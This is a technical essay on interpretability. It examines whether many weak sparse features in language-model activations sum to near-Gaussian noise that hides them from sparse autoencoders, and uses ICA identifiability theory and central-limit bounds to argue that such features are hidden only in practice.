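# Many weak sparse features as effective Gaussian noise in neural network activations

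## What is the claim that weak features act as noise?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying the numbers inside it. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers holds a list of d numbers for every token, where d is usually a few thousand. This list is the layer's activation vector, x. Researchers try to break x into features, parts that each track one property of the text, such as being written in French or mentioning tennis.

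Methods that search a network's activations for features recover many of them but leave a remainder. This remainder may come from a vast number of features in each layer that are too small to stand out individually. Their sum would look like noise from a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. A mean and a covariance matrix (the table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together) completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so it contains no other information about the directions of the features that produced it. These features would be real parts of the network's computation but would look like noise to anyone searching the activations for structure.

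Whether weak features count as noise depends on the observer. The network's later layers may already have weights aligned with these features' directions, while a researcher working from activation vectors has to discover them.

### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture of features from which the argument starts. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the d-dimensional space, and features that are present together add up. Word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to words, give the classic illustration: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". In symbols,

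x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + … + r

where the sum runs over the features active on the token. Each v is a direction of length one, each a is an amplitude, and r is whatever else the layer holds. A feature also has a frequency p, the fraction of tokens on which it appears.

The argument depends on distinguishing a feature's frequency, p, from its amplitude, a. Suppose that everything except the feature of interest has a standard deviation of 1 along that feature's direction (this is the background spread, τ). A feature with amplitude 10 that appears on one token in a million contributes a variance of about p × a² = 0.0001, and so does a feature with amplitude 0.1 that appears on one token in a hundred. The first feature is rare, but its amplitude is ten times the background spread. The second appears far more often but is weak, because its amplitude is only a tenth of the background spread.

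A layer with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. Superposition means storing the features in directions that overlap. The overlap can be small because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks trained to compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. In one example, the network had two dimensions for five features. When every feature was usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

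Features with overlapping directions interfere, because reading along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore reserve the word "superposition" for cases where the directions overlap and a single decoder can still read each feature back to a stated accuracy. Their smallest example has two sparse features on one line. A decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. The nonlinear decoder succeeds because the two features are seldom active together, so it loses that advantage when hundreds of small features are active together on every token.

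### Two methods for finding the directions

Nobody knows the list of directions in advance, so a method has to learn them from the activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds x from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two steps in a form that covers most designs:

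h = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The encoder (the first line) shifts x by a bias, compares it with a learned pattern for each dictionary entry and adds a second bias. It then applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero result by that entry's direction and sums the products. Training minimizes the squared length of x − x̂ plus, in most designs, a penalty for having many nonzero numbers in h. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in h.

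Researchers call a dictionary entry a latent. The width of an SAE is its number of latents, and L0 is the average number of latents active per token. One SAE that Engels and colleagues examined, for a layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the variance of the error x − x̂ divided by the variance of x. An FVU of 0.2 means that the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variance.

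FVU can mislead because the highest-variance directions dominate it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous values put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. In such a model, a dictionary can explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss 33% of the variance outside that direction. A dictionary could similarly miss many weak features with little effect on FVU.

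In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) start from a strict version of the additive model, in which every activation vector is exactly a sum of a limited number of features. They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, no smaller dictionary can describe the activations exactly unless it allows at least twice as many features per input. They also prove that larger SAEs, with suitably chosen sparsity, should recover more of the features, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, and about 70% of the features in the SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger one. This is decent evidence that common features exist and that SAEs find them. But the noise argument is about a case that the strict model excludes, in which so many small features are active on the same token that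 no short sum describes x.

The underlying logic is easier to see in independent component analysis (ICA), which is older than the SAE. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces the method with two people talking in a room and two microphones, each of which records a different blend of their voices. ICA recovers the voices from the blends alone by assuming that the voices are statistically independent. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that sums of independent random quantities tend towards a Gaussian. A blend of two voices is usually closer to Gaussian than either voice, so the algorithm isolates one speaker by searching for the least Gaussian combination of the recordings.

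A common measure for the search is excess kurtosis. For a quantity with mean zero and variance one, it is the average fourth power minus three. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a quantity that, like a sparse feature, is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. For example, a feature that is absent on 99% of tokens and otherwise takes the value +10 or −10 with equal chance has variance 1 and excess kurtosis 97.

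An SAE's training objective rewards the property that kurtosis measures, although the SAE never computes kurtosis. A few latents can reconstruct x accurately only if x is close to a sum of a few feature vectors on most tokens. If x were Gaussian with mean zero, the expected loss of any dictionary would depend only on the covariance of x. Two entirely different sets of features with the same covariance would then give the SAE the same training problem.

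### Why a Gaussian cloud has no preferred axes

Suppose two independent Gaussian sources each have mean zero and variance one. Their joint density at the point (s₁, s₂) is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A plot of one source against the other is therefore a round cloud, and its distribution stays the same under any rotation. This means we can't tell from the cloud which axes correspond to the two sources.

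Stretching a Gaussian cloud does not reveal which directions were mixed to produce it. In Hyvärinen and Oja's example of mixing, each data point is s₁ times the direction (2, 2) plus s₂ times the direction (3, 1). If the sources s₁ and s₂ are Gaussian, the data form a tilted ellipse whose coordinates have variances 13 and 5 and covariance 7. Rotating the sources by 45 degrees before mixing them is equivalent to replacing the directions with (3.54, 2.12) and (0.71, −0.71), and it leaves the variances and covariance unchanged. Those three numbers fully determine a Gaussian centred on zero, so both pairs of directions produce the same distribution and cannot be distinguished with any number of samples.

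Principal component analysis (the standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance) will find the ellipse's long axis, which lies at about 30 degrees to the horizontal. That axis results from adding the two sources together and matches neither of their directions, which lie at 45 and 18 degrees.

The directions of non-Gaussian sources can be seen in the data. Hyvärinen and Oja use sources spread evenly over an interval, which fill a square before mixing and a parallelogram afterwards, with edges along (2, 2) and (3, 1). The directions are even clearer when the sources are sparse. In a plot of two of the unmixed features with values of ±10 described above, nearly all the points sit at the centre and almost all the rest lie on the two axes, forming a cross. The excess kurtosis along a line at angle θ is 97 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is 97 on either axis and 48.5 halfway between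 them. An algorithm can therefore find the axes by searching for the angles with the highest kurtosis. This doesn't work for the Gaussian cloud, because its excess kurtosis is zero at every angle.

*Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) gives the general form of the result. Most ICA algorithms begin by whitening the data, which makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance one. Non-Gaussian data still contain much information after this step, but whitened Gaussian data contain none that could determine the remaining rotation, so it stays arbitrary.

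### Where the idea came from

*Toy Models of Superposition* contains several parts of the argument in scattered remarks. Elhage and colleagues ask what would follow if many "sparse, rare, individually unimportant features" were collectively very important, and they say they often imagine an infinite number of features whose importance falls towards zero. They note that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably occur on far fewer than one token in a million.

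The remark about Gaussians is in a footnote about generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. Designers often assume that the internal codes of these generative models are Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues note that sparse variables are very far from Gaussian, but that a superposition of many of them looks gradually more Gaussian by the central limit theorem. They conclude that the Gaussian assumption may force such models *into* superposition. The footnote does not discuss features becoming hard to find.

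Two years later Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, argued in a short note titled "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?" that most features might be out of reach. The note appeared in *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection that Anthropic asks readers to treat like thoughts shared at a lab meeting. Anthropic had trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features of its model Claude, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had resolved, each correspondingly rarer. Claude also had information about Olah himself, but the team was a long way from extracting a feature for him. Olah added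 that networks might also have features for memorised passages, which could be numerous and extremely sparse.

In the note, Olah compares dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first and fainter ones as it improves. A large share of features may remain unseen, and Olah calls these "dark matter", a term borrowed from astronomy. The note describes them as "essentially invisible" because they are rare. It doesn't mention the central limit theorem or Gaussians, and Olah left open whether a far more efficient form of dictionary learning could resolve these features.

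The term has since acquired a second meaning. Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" for the unexplained variance in the activations, meaning the error vector that remains after an SAE reconstructs them. A researcher can compute this error for any token, but must infer the existence of the features that Olah calls dark matter. Either can exist without much of the other. Shi and colleagues point out that the penalty in some SAEs shrinks the amplitudes of correctly identified latents, which produces error even when no feature is missing. Conversely, a feature that appears on one token in a billion adds almost nothing to the average error, even if the SAE misses it entirely. (Shi and colleagues also find the term applied to the share of a model's computational pathways that an analysis leaves unexplained, and to the share of prompts for which it yields no satisfying explanation.) The weak-feature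 argument tries to explain dark matter in Engels and colleagues' sense as the effect of something close to Olah's dark matter.

### The argument in five premises

Assembled from these parts, the argument runs as follows.

1. A layer carries many weak features, and a large number of them are active on a typical token. Olah's coffee shops support only part of this, namely that features are numerous and rare. How many are active together depends on the sum of their frequencies, the co-active count K. If 1.3 billion features, a hundred times Anthropic's 13 million, had a K of 100, the average feature would appear on one token in 13 million. If the same features had a K of 1, a typical token would hold one or two of them, or none, and there would be no crowd to hide in. That each feature is also weak, with an amplitude well below the background spread, is a further assumption.

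2. The sum of these features is close to Gaussian. The footnote by Elhage and colleagues contains the reason, the central limit theorem. The theorem comes with conditions: in its basic form the features must be independent of one another, and no small group may dominate the total.

3. A near-Gaussian sum hides the directions of its parts. ICA theory proves this for sums that are exactly Gaussian. A sum of finitely many sparse features never quite is, so it retains some trace of its directions, and the premise becomes a matter of how faint the trace is and how much data a researcher has.

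4. SAEs therefore miss weak features. An SAE might also miss them for reasons that involve no Gaussian at all. In a model of SAE training by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, features have equal amplitude and differ only in frequency. The best use of N latents is then to assign one to each of the N most common features. Everything rarer goes unlearned simply because the dictionary has run out of entries.

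5. The missed features account for the error that persists as SAEs grow. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did suggest that unstructured noise in the activations might be behind it, though without tracing the noise to features. There are rival explanations too. Michaud and colleagues consider features that fill a curved surface instead of a single direction, which an SAE can go on covering with ever finer patches. In one of their simulations, a single very common feature of this type absorbed so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them discovered only 3 million features.

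No one appears to have published the five premises as a single argument. Michaud and colleagues come close to connecting the first and fourth. Citing Olah's note, they give "an extraordinary number of very rare features" as one reason SAEs may miss structure, but the explanation again relies only on rarity. Shi and colleagues treat rare features and dense structure as separate contributions to SAE error, whereas the weak-feature argument would derive the dense structure from the rare features. They also hold that connecting the persistent error to superposition requires additional assumptions, and premises 2 and 3 are such assumptions.

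## When is a sum of rare, small features close to Gaussian?

Whether weak features add up to something close to Gaussian (Premise 2) depends mainly on the co-active count K, the average number of them active on one token. The total number of features matters far less. K must be much larger for the whole activation vector to be close to Gaussian than for the sum along a single direction.

### One feature

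The simplest feature is on, with amplitude a, for a fraction p of tokens and off for the rest. Cumulants describe the shape of such a quantity. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth compares its tails with those of a Gaussian of the same variance. For an on/off feature they are

mean = pa

variance = p(1 − p)a²

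third cumulant = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)a³

fourth cumulant = p(1 − p)(1 − 6p(1 − p))a⁴

The fourth cumulant is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, minus three times the squared variance. When p is small, all the brackets are close to 1, so the last three lines reduce to pa², pa³ and pa⁴.

Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. Here it equals 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, or about 1/p when p is small. The amplitude cancels, so a feature that appears on one token in ten thousand has an excess kurtosis of about 10,000 whether it is strong or weak.

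### Adding many features

Cumulants are convenient because each cumulant of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their cumulants of the same order. Multiplying a quantity by c multiplies its variance by c² and its fourth cumulant by c⁴. These two rules are enough to find the variance and fourth cumulant of the sum of all the features.

Suppose a layer has N independent on/off features with the same a and p, and their directions are random in d-dimensional space. We measure their sum along a unit vector u, chosen without knowing the features' directions. An active feature with direction v contributes a × (u·v), where the overlap u·v is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The feature's contribution therefore has variance pa²(u·v)² and fourth cumulant pa⁴(u·v)⁴.

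For random directions, the average of (u·v)² is 1/d. The average of (u·v)⁴ is 3/(d(d + 2)), which follows from the moments of random rotations listed by Meckes (2008), in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*, and is close to 3/d² when d is large. Adding up N features gives

variance ≈ Np × a²/d

fourth cumulant ≈ Np × 3a⁴/d²

excess kurtosis ≈ (3Np·a⁴/d²) / (Np·a²/d)² = 3/(Np) = 3/K

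The amplitude and the dimension cancel, leaving only K. The 3 appears because the features overlap unequally with u, so those closer to u contribute more. If every feature had the same overlap with u, the excess kurtosis would be 1/K.

The table applies the formula to four layers. The last row uses the 1.3 billion features suggested by Olah's estimate, each with a frequency of one token in 1.3 billion.

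| Features (N) | Frequency (p) | Co-active count (K) | Excess kurtosis along a random direction | Tokens with no active feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.015 | almost none |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.03 | almost none |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 1 | 3 | 37% |
| 1.3 billion | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 | 3 | 37% |

(The thousand-feature layer comes out below 0.03 because p = 0.1 is too large for the small-p approximation, so its figure uses the exact cumulants.)

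An excess kurtosis of 0.03 is tiny. About 0.29% of the million-feature layer's values are more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. An excess kurtosis of 3 is that of the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. When K is 1, no feature is active on 37% of tokens, and exactly one is active on another 37%, where the sum is just that feature's vector. Going from 100,000 features to 1.3 billion changes nothing as long as each becomes proportionally rarer.

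### Unequal features

Real features differ in both frequency and amplitude. The same derivation then gives an excess kurtosis of 3/K_eff, where the effective co-active count is

K_eff = (sum of p·a²)² / (sum of p·a⁴)

K_eff equals K when all the features are alike and is smaller when a few of them dominate. If the million-feature layer has amplitudes of 1, adding 100 features with amplitude 10, each active on one token in a hundred, raises the average number of active features only from 100 to 101. But it raises the sum of p·a² from 100 to 200 and the sum of p·a⁴ from 100 to 10,100, so K_eff drops to about 4 and the excess kurtosis rises from 0.03 to about 0.76. The premise is therefore more plausible for the error that an SAE leaves than for the activation vector itself, because the SAE has already removed many of the strong features.

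Amplitudes that vary from token to token have a smaller effect. The formula then uses the averages of a² and a⁴ over the tokens where the feature is active. In the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues, an active feature's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the averages are 1/3 and 1/5, and K_eff is K/1.8.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates superposition with toy features drawn from a very heavy-tailed distribution, a Lomax with shape 1, for which the average of a² is infinite. The usual central limit theorem doesn't apply to a sum of such features, however many are active, because the largest contribution stays comparable to the spread of the whole sum.

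### What the central limit theorem requires

The general requirement behind these calculations is the Lindeberg condition. It concerns deviations of single terms from their means that exceed a fixed fraction, say 1%, of the total's standard deviation. Whatever the fraction, the share of the total variance that comes from these deviations must shrink to zero as the number of terms grows.

For equal on/off features, whether the condition holds depends on K. An active feature typically contributes about a/√d along u, and the sum has standard deviation a√(K/d), so each active feature contributes roughly 1/√K of a standard deviation. As K grows without limit, each contribution becomes negligible and the sum tends to a Gaussian, but the condition fails if K stays at 1.

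The Lindeberg condition fails in the table's third row, even though each of the 100,000 features supplies only one part in 100,000 of the variance. Each share is small because the feature is nearly always absent, but when the feature appears, it is as large as the typical spread of the entire sum. When every term's share of the variance shrinks to zero, the sum approaches a Gaussian if and only if the Lindeberg condition holds.

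The Berry–Esseen theorem adds a guarantee for finite sums. Let s be the standard deviation of the sum, and compare the probability that the sum falls below a threshold with the probability for a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For every threshold, the gap is at most

C × (sum over the terms of the average of |deviation|³) / s³

For N identical on/off terms, the Berry-Esseen bound is about C/√K. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) uses C = 0.4690 for identical terms of any kind and cites an earlier proof by Schulz that 0.4097 is enough for on/off terms. It also proves that 0.4097 works for every distribution, but only with more than e^(10¹⁷) terms. With K = 100, the on/off constant guarantees a gap of at most 0.041. The unequal overlaps of a random direction roughly double this bound, to about 0.09.

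The actual gap is much smaller, about 0.0007 for the million-feature layer. The theorem has to cover lopsided sums and sums whose values are evenly spaced, and either can produce a gap of order 1/√K. Along a random direction, positive and negative overlaps cancel most of the lopsidedness, and unequal overlaps break up the even spacing. The remaining gap comes mainly from kurtosis, whose effect shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

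### When only a few features are active

If features become more numerous and rarer at the same rate, K stays fixed and the sum approaches a different limit, in which the number of active features follows a Poisson distribution with mean K. This is the standard distribution for counts of many unlikely, independent events. Le Cam showed in 1960 that using the Poisson distribution misstates the probability of any set of counts by at most the sum of the p². *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) sets out the proof, which pairs each on/off variable with a Poisson variable of the same mean so that the two differ with probability at most p². For 100,000 features with p = 0.00001, the error is at most one in 100,000.

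The sum of the features then has a compound Poisson distribution. One can simulate it by drawing the number of active features from the Poisson distribution, picking that many features at random and adding up their contributions. An insurer can model a year's claims the same way, as a random number of claims of random sizes. *Poisson approximation* (2019), a survey of the subject, lists insurance among its important applications.

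The compound Poisson description needs almost no assumptions about amplitude. Götze and Zaitsev (2018), in *Rare events and Poisson point processes*, discuss sums of independent terms, each nonzero with probability at most p. The distribution function of such a sum is within a constant times p of the compound Poisson one, whatever the terms' nonzero values. The constant is the same for all such sums along one direction, but depends on d in d dimensions. The compound Poisson distribution is therefore a good description along one direction whether K is 1 or 100, including for the heavy-tailed Lomax features. With well-behaved amplitudes, it approaches a Gaussian as K grows.

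### One direction and the whole vector

So far, "close to Gaussian" has referred to the sum along one random direction. A Gaussian vector is Gaussian along every direction, but a vector can look Gaussian along nearly every direction and still be far from Gaussian as a whole.

Diaconis and Freedman found in 1984 that this situation is common. Meckes explains that if a large collection of high-dimensional data vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to one another, most one-dimensional projections of the data are close to Gaussian, regardless of how the data are structured. Even the corners of a high-dimensional cube meet these conditions. Meckes also bounds the number of random directions one would have to try to find a clearly non-Gaussian projection, and under suitable conditions this number grows exponentially with the dimension. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On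 Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, therefore warn against concluding that data are jointly Gaussian because several projections look normal.

When K = 100, for example, the squared length of the sum of weak features varies by only about 10% from token to token, and the sums on two different tokens are nearly perpendicular because the tokens rarely share a feature. The sums will therefore have an approximately Gaussian distribution when projected onto almost any randomly chosen direction.

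But suppose the layer has 4,000 dimensions. On each token, the sum combines about 100 feature directions, so it lies in a subspace with about 100 dimensions. A Gaussian vector with the same covariance would spread through all 4,000. Other tokens use other subspaces, but N features can form only finitely many of them, and the Gaussian vector would have probability zero of lying in any of them. The layer's other contents will blur these subspaces, and how much structure remains depends on how large those contents are.

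The same layer looks very different along a feature's own direction. Each of the other features contributes an average variance of pa²/d there, so together they produce a background spread of τ = a√(K/d). If they are the whole background, the signal-to-noise ratio is

a/τ = √(d/K)

With d = 4,000 and K = 100, this ratio is 6.3. Each feature is more than six times the background spread whenever it appears, so it isn't weak, even though a random projection of the layer is almost perfectly Gaussian. A ratio of 0.1 would require K = 400,000. Even if the layer had 1.3 billion features, the average one would then have to appear on about one token in 3,000, which is implausibly often for a feature as specific as one small coffee shop. If features are rarer than that, most of the background has to come from something else, such as stronger features that the SAE reconstructs badly or activity that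 doesn't consist of sparse features.

This seriously limits the weak-feature argument. A K of 100 satisfies premise 2 along random directions, but it doesn't make equal features weak enough to be masked by one another.

### How large K must be for the whole vector

Even the length of the vector can distinguish a sum of sparse features from a Gaussian. For a Gaussian vector with equal variance in d = 4,000 directions, the standard deviation of the squared length is about √(2/d) of its mean, or 2.2%. For a sum of on/off features with an average of K active at once, the number of active features also varies, which raises this to √(1/K + 2/d), or about 10% when K = 100. The two length distributions are hard to tell apart only when K is well above d.

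*Effective-dimension bounds in the central limit theorem for centered Euclidean balls* (Naumov, Samsonov and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. For n independent terms of comparable size, the error in the distribution of the sum's length is at most a constant times r/n, where r is the effective rank. This is the total variance divided by the largest variance along any direction, and it equals d when all directions have the same variance. The theorem assumes that each term has bounded kurtosis along every direction, which fits rare features poorly because a single feature has a kurtosis of about 1/p. Still, the calculation above gives the same scaling with K in place of n.

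A stricter comparison covers every convex set, a region without dents or holes, such as a ball, a box or everything on one side of a plane. The comparison has to be restricted to some class of sets because on/off features with fixed amplitudes can produce only finitely many vectors. Their sum always lies in the set of those vectors, while a Gaussian has probability zero of landing there, however large K is.

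Until recently, bounds for convex sets in d dimensions had an extra factor of d^(1/4). Two papers from November 2026 removed it. Zhilova (2026), in *Sharp and explicit Berry–Esseen inequalities over convex sets*, rescales the sum so that it has variance 1 in every direction. The largest difference in probability between the sum and a Gaussian, over all convex sets, is then at most 16.88 × δ, where δ² is the sum of the average fourth powers of the terms' lengths.

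To apply this to N equal on/off features whose directions spread evenly through the space, note that a feature has a rescaled length of about √(d/(Np)) when it is on. The average fourth power of its length is therefore about p × d²/(Np)², and adding up N features gives δ² = d²/K. The guarantee becomes

largest difference ≤ 16.88 × d/√K

With d = 4,000, K must exceed about 4.6 billion before this bound drops below 1 and rules anything out. To guarantee a difference below 0.1, K must be about 460 billion. But K can't exceed the number of features, which is only 1.3 billion by Olah's estimate. The other paper, *The multivariate Berry–Esseen theorem with an absolute constant* (Ling, 2026), uses third powers of the lengths and a constant of 980. It needs weaker assumptions, but for these features it gives a bound of 980 × d^1.5/√K, which is even less useful.

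Zhilova constructs well-behaved distributions for which the error over convex sets is of order d/√n after n terms, so no theorem with assumptions this general could guarantee a small error with much fewer than d² terms. This is the worst case, and the sum in a real layer may be much closer to Gaussian, even if no theorem guarantees it.

*Optimal dimension growth rates in the high dimensional Central Limit Theorems* (Choudhury and Das, 2026) gives an example in which a single rare feature keeps a sum from being close to Gaussian. Each of the n terms is Gaussian in every direction except one, which is equally close to all d coordinate axes. Along that direction, the term is an on/off variable that is on with probability p = 1/(1 + d²), shifted and rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. The individual coordinates look unremarkable because their fourth moments stay bounded. But with probability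 at least e^(−n/d²), none of the n variables is on, and the sum then takes one exact value along the special direction. A Gaussian assigns zero probability to any single value, so the sum is not close to Gaussian until n is much larger than d².

### Features that appear together

All these calculations assume that features appear independently, but in real text they don't. For example, a passage about San Francisco makes many features for the city's streets and cafés more likely at once.

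The effect of such correlations is easiest to see if we treat the sum as a mixture of Gaussians. Dümbgen and Zerial show that when most projections of high-dimensional data approach the same distribution, that distribution is always a mixture of Gaussians with the same mean and different variances. The squared lengths of the data vectors determine the distribution of the variances. In one of their examples, the coordinates are rare on/off variables, and the variance is proportional to the number that are on, which follows a Poisson distribution.

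If a zero-mean Gaussian has a variance V that itself varies, the mixture has variance mean(V) and an average fourth power of 3 × mean(V²). Its excess kurtosis is therefore

3 × Var(V) / mean(V)²

For independent rare features, V is proportional to the number active on the token, which has mean K and variance K. The formula then gives 3K/K² = 3/K, as before, so the excess kurtosis along a random direction comes from fluctuations in the number of active features.

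Correlations can make the number of active features fluctuate more or less. If features always appear in groups of ten, each group behaves like one feature with an amplitude of about a√10. Only a tenth as many groups as features are active at a time, so the excess kurtosis is 30/K instead of 3/K. Features that exclude one another have the opposite effect. If exactly 100 features are active on every token, the excess kurtosis along a random direction is practically zero.

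A more persistent departure from the Gaussian arises when K itself differs between contexts, for instance because legal text activates more weak features than a shopping list does. Writing K for the average over all contexts, the total excess kurtosis is then about

3/K + 3 × Var(K)/K²

Suppose that half of all tokens come from contexts with a co-active count of 50 and the other half from contexts with 150. The average is 100 and the variance is 2,500, so the second term is 0.75, 25 times the first. Adding features until the counts are 5,000 and 15,000 almost eliminates the first term but leaves the second at 0.75, because the sum is nearly Gaussian within each context but its width differs between contexts. For the second term to be smaller than the first when K = 100, the standard deviation of the count between contexts would have to be below 10. Ordinary text seems unlikely to be that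 uniform, so a heavy-tailed sum is probably more realistic than a plain Gaussian.

These heavier tails don't necessarily make the features easier to find. If all the features become more or less common together, the second term is the same in every direction, so searching for high kurtosis won't single out any direction. But if different contexts activate different features, the covariance changes shape between contexts, and comparing contexts can show which part of the space each group of features occupies.

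## Are the features hidden in principle or only in practice?

The distribution of the activation vectors determines the direction of every feature, provided that the features are finite in number, appear independently, add up linearly and point along different lines. This holds however weak the features are and however many are active on the same token. Premise 3, that a near-Gaussian sum hides the directions of its parts, is therefore false under these conditions when data is unlimited. Such features can be hidden only in practice, by a shortage of data or computing power.

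The proof comes from the theory of ICA, which writes the data as x = As. The columns of the matrix A are the feature directions, and s lists their amplitudes, or sources. The data can't fix the scale or order of the columns, because x stays the same if we double a column and halve its source, or if we reorder the columns and sources together. A is called identifiable if the distribution of x determines everything about it except the scale and order of its columns.

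### Why two Gaussian sources are too many

The basic theorem goes back to Comon (1994), *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* If there are as many independent sources as dimensions and A is invertible, then A is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

The theorem follows from a result that Darmois and Skitovich published in the 1950s. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian.

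Suppose a different matrix B and different independent sources r explain the same data, so that As = Br. Multiplying by the inverse of B expresses each new source as a weighted sum of the old ones. Unless the new sources are the old ones reordered and rescaled, some old source appears in two of the new ones. Those two are independent, so the source they share must be Gaussian. If they shared only that source, they would be correlated, so they must also share a second Gaussian source that cancels the correlation.

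For example, suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent sources with variance one. Then s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ are uncorrelated. If the sources are Gaussian, these combinations are also independent, so they are an equally good pair of sources. But if s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, s₁ + s₂ is +2 or −2 exactly when s₁ − s₂ is 0. The combinations are therefore dependent, and we can rule them out as sources.

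The tilted ellipse from earlier is a special case. If every source is Gaussian with variance one, we can learn only the covariance matrix from the data. This matrix is AAᵀ (A multiplied by its transpose), and replacing A with AQ leaves it unchanged for any rotation Q. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, AAᵀ contains about 8 million distinct numbers, while specifying the directions of 1.3 billion features would take 5.2 trillion.

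### More features than dimensions

Comon's theorem doesn't cover superposition, where A has more columns than rows and no inverse. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) completes the theory for this case.

An older result shows that when no source is Gaussian, the mixing matrix A is identifiable if and only if no two of its columns lie on the same line, however many sources there are. Superposition can violate this condition, since the toy network of Elhage and colleagues sometimes stored two features in exactly opposite directions. ICA treats such a pair as one source with positive and negative values. Little is lost, because the line is still identifiable and the two features, if rare, will seldom be active together.

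If two or more sources are Gaussian, A is not identifiable, no matter how many other sources there are. We can rotate two of the Gaussian sources, as in the ellipse example, which changes their columns of A but not the distribution of the data.

Wang and Seigal settle the case of exactly one Gaussian source. Almost every matrix A with d rows is identifiable with up to d(d − 1)/2 sources. Beyond that, identifiability fails, apart from a borderline case with one more source in some dimensions. For d = 4,000, the limit is 7,998,000 sources, far below the 1.3 billion features that Olah's estimate suggests.

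But the limit applies only to the direction of the Gaussian source. One of Wang and Seigal's examples has two dimensions and two non-Gaussian sources, s₁ and s₂. With r₁ and r₂ as independent standard Gaussians, each data point is

(s₁ + r₁ + r₂, s₂ + 2r₂)

We can attribute the data to three independent sources in at least two ways. The first has s₁ along (1, 0), s₂ − r₁ + r₂ along (0, 1) and a Gaussian source r₁ + r₂ along (1, 1). The second has s₁ + r₁ along (1, 0), s₂ along (0, 1) and a Gaussian source r₂ along (1, 2). The direction of the Gaussian source differs between the two, but the non-Gaussian sources have the same directions, as they do in general. One Gaussian source would therefore not hide any of 1.3 billion sparse features.

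Eriksson and Koivunen's *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models* distinguishes identifiable models, in which the directions can be recovered, from separable ones, in which a matrix applied to x returns the sources themselves. A model can be separable only if it has no more sources than dimensions. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so a researcher who knew every direction exactly would still need a nonlinear method to work out which features are active on a given token and how strongly.

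### Gaussian noise does not hide the directions

A real layer may also contain noise that isn't made of features. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that this noise does not hide the feature directions either. The model is x = As + E, where s contains the sources and E is Gaussian noise that is independent of them and can have any covariance matrix. If the sources are non-Gaussian and independent of each other, and no two columns of A lie on the same line, the distribution of x determines the number of columns and their directions. The sources can again outnumber the dimensions.

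Cumulants give the intuition. Belkin, Rademacher and Voss (2013), in *Blind Signal Separation in the Presence of Gaussian Noise*, base a recovery method on the fact that Gaussian noise adds nothing to cumulants above order two. The fourth cumulant of x along a unit vector u is therefore

sum over features of κ₄ × (u·v)⁴

where κ₄ is the fourth cumulant of the feature's amplitude. The noise doesn't appear in the formula, however strong it is.

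Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to the weak feature from earlier, which has amplitude a = 0.1 and is active on a fraction p = 0.01 of tokens. The feature alone has an excess kurtosis of about 95. Along the feature's direction, the sum of feature and noise has a fourth cumulant of about pa⁴, or one millionth. A Gaussian's fourth cumulant is exactly zero, so with unlimited data we could distinguish the sum from a Gaussian.

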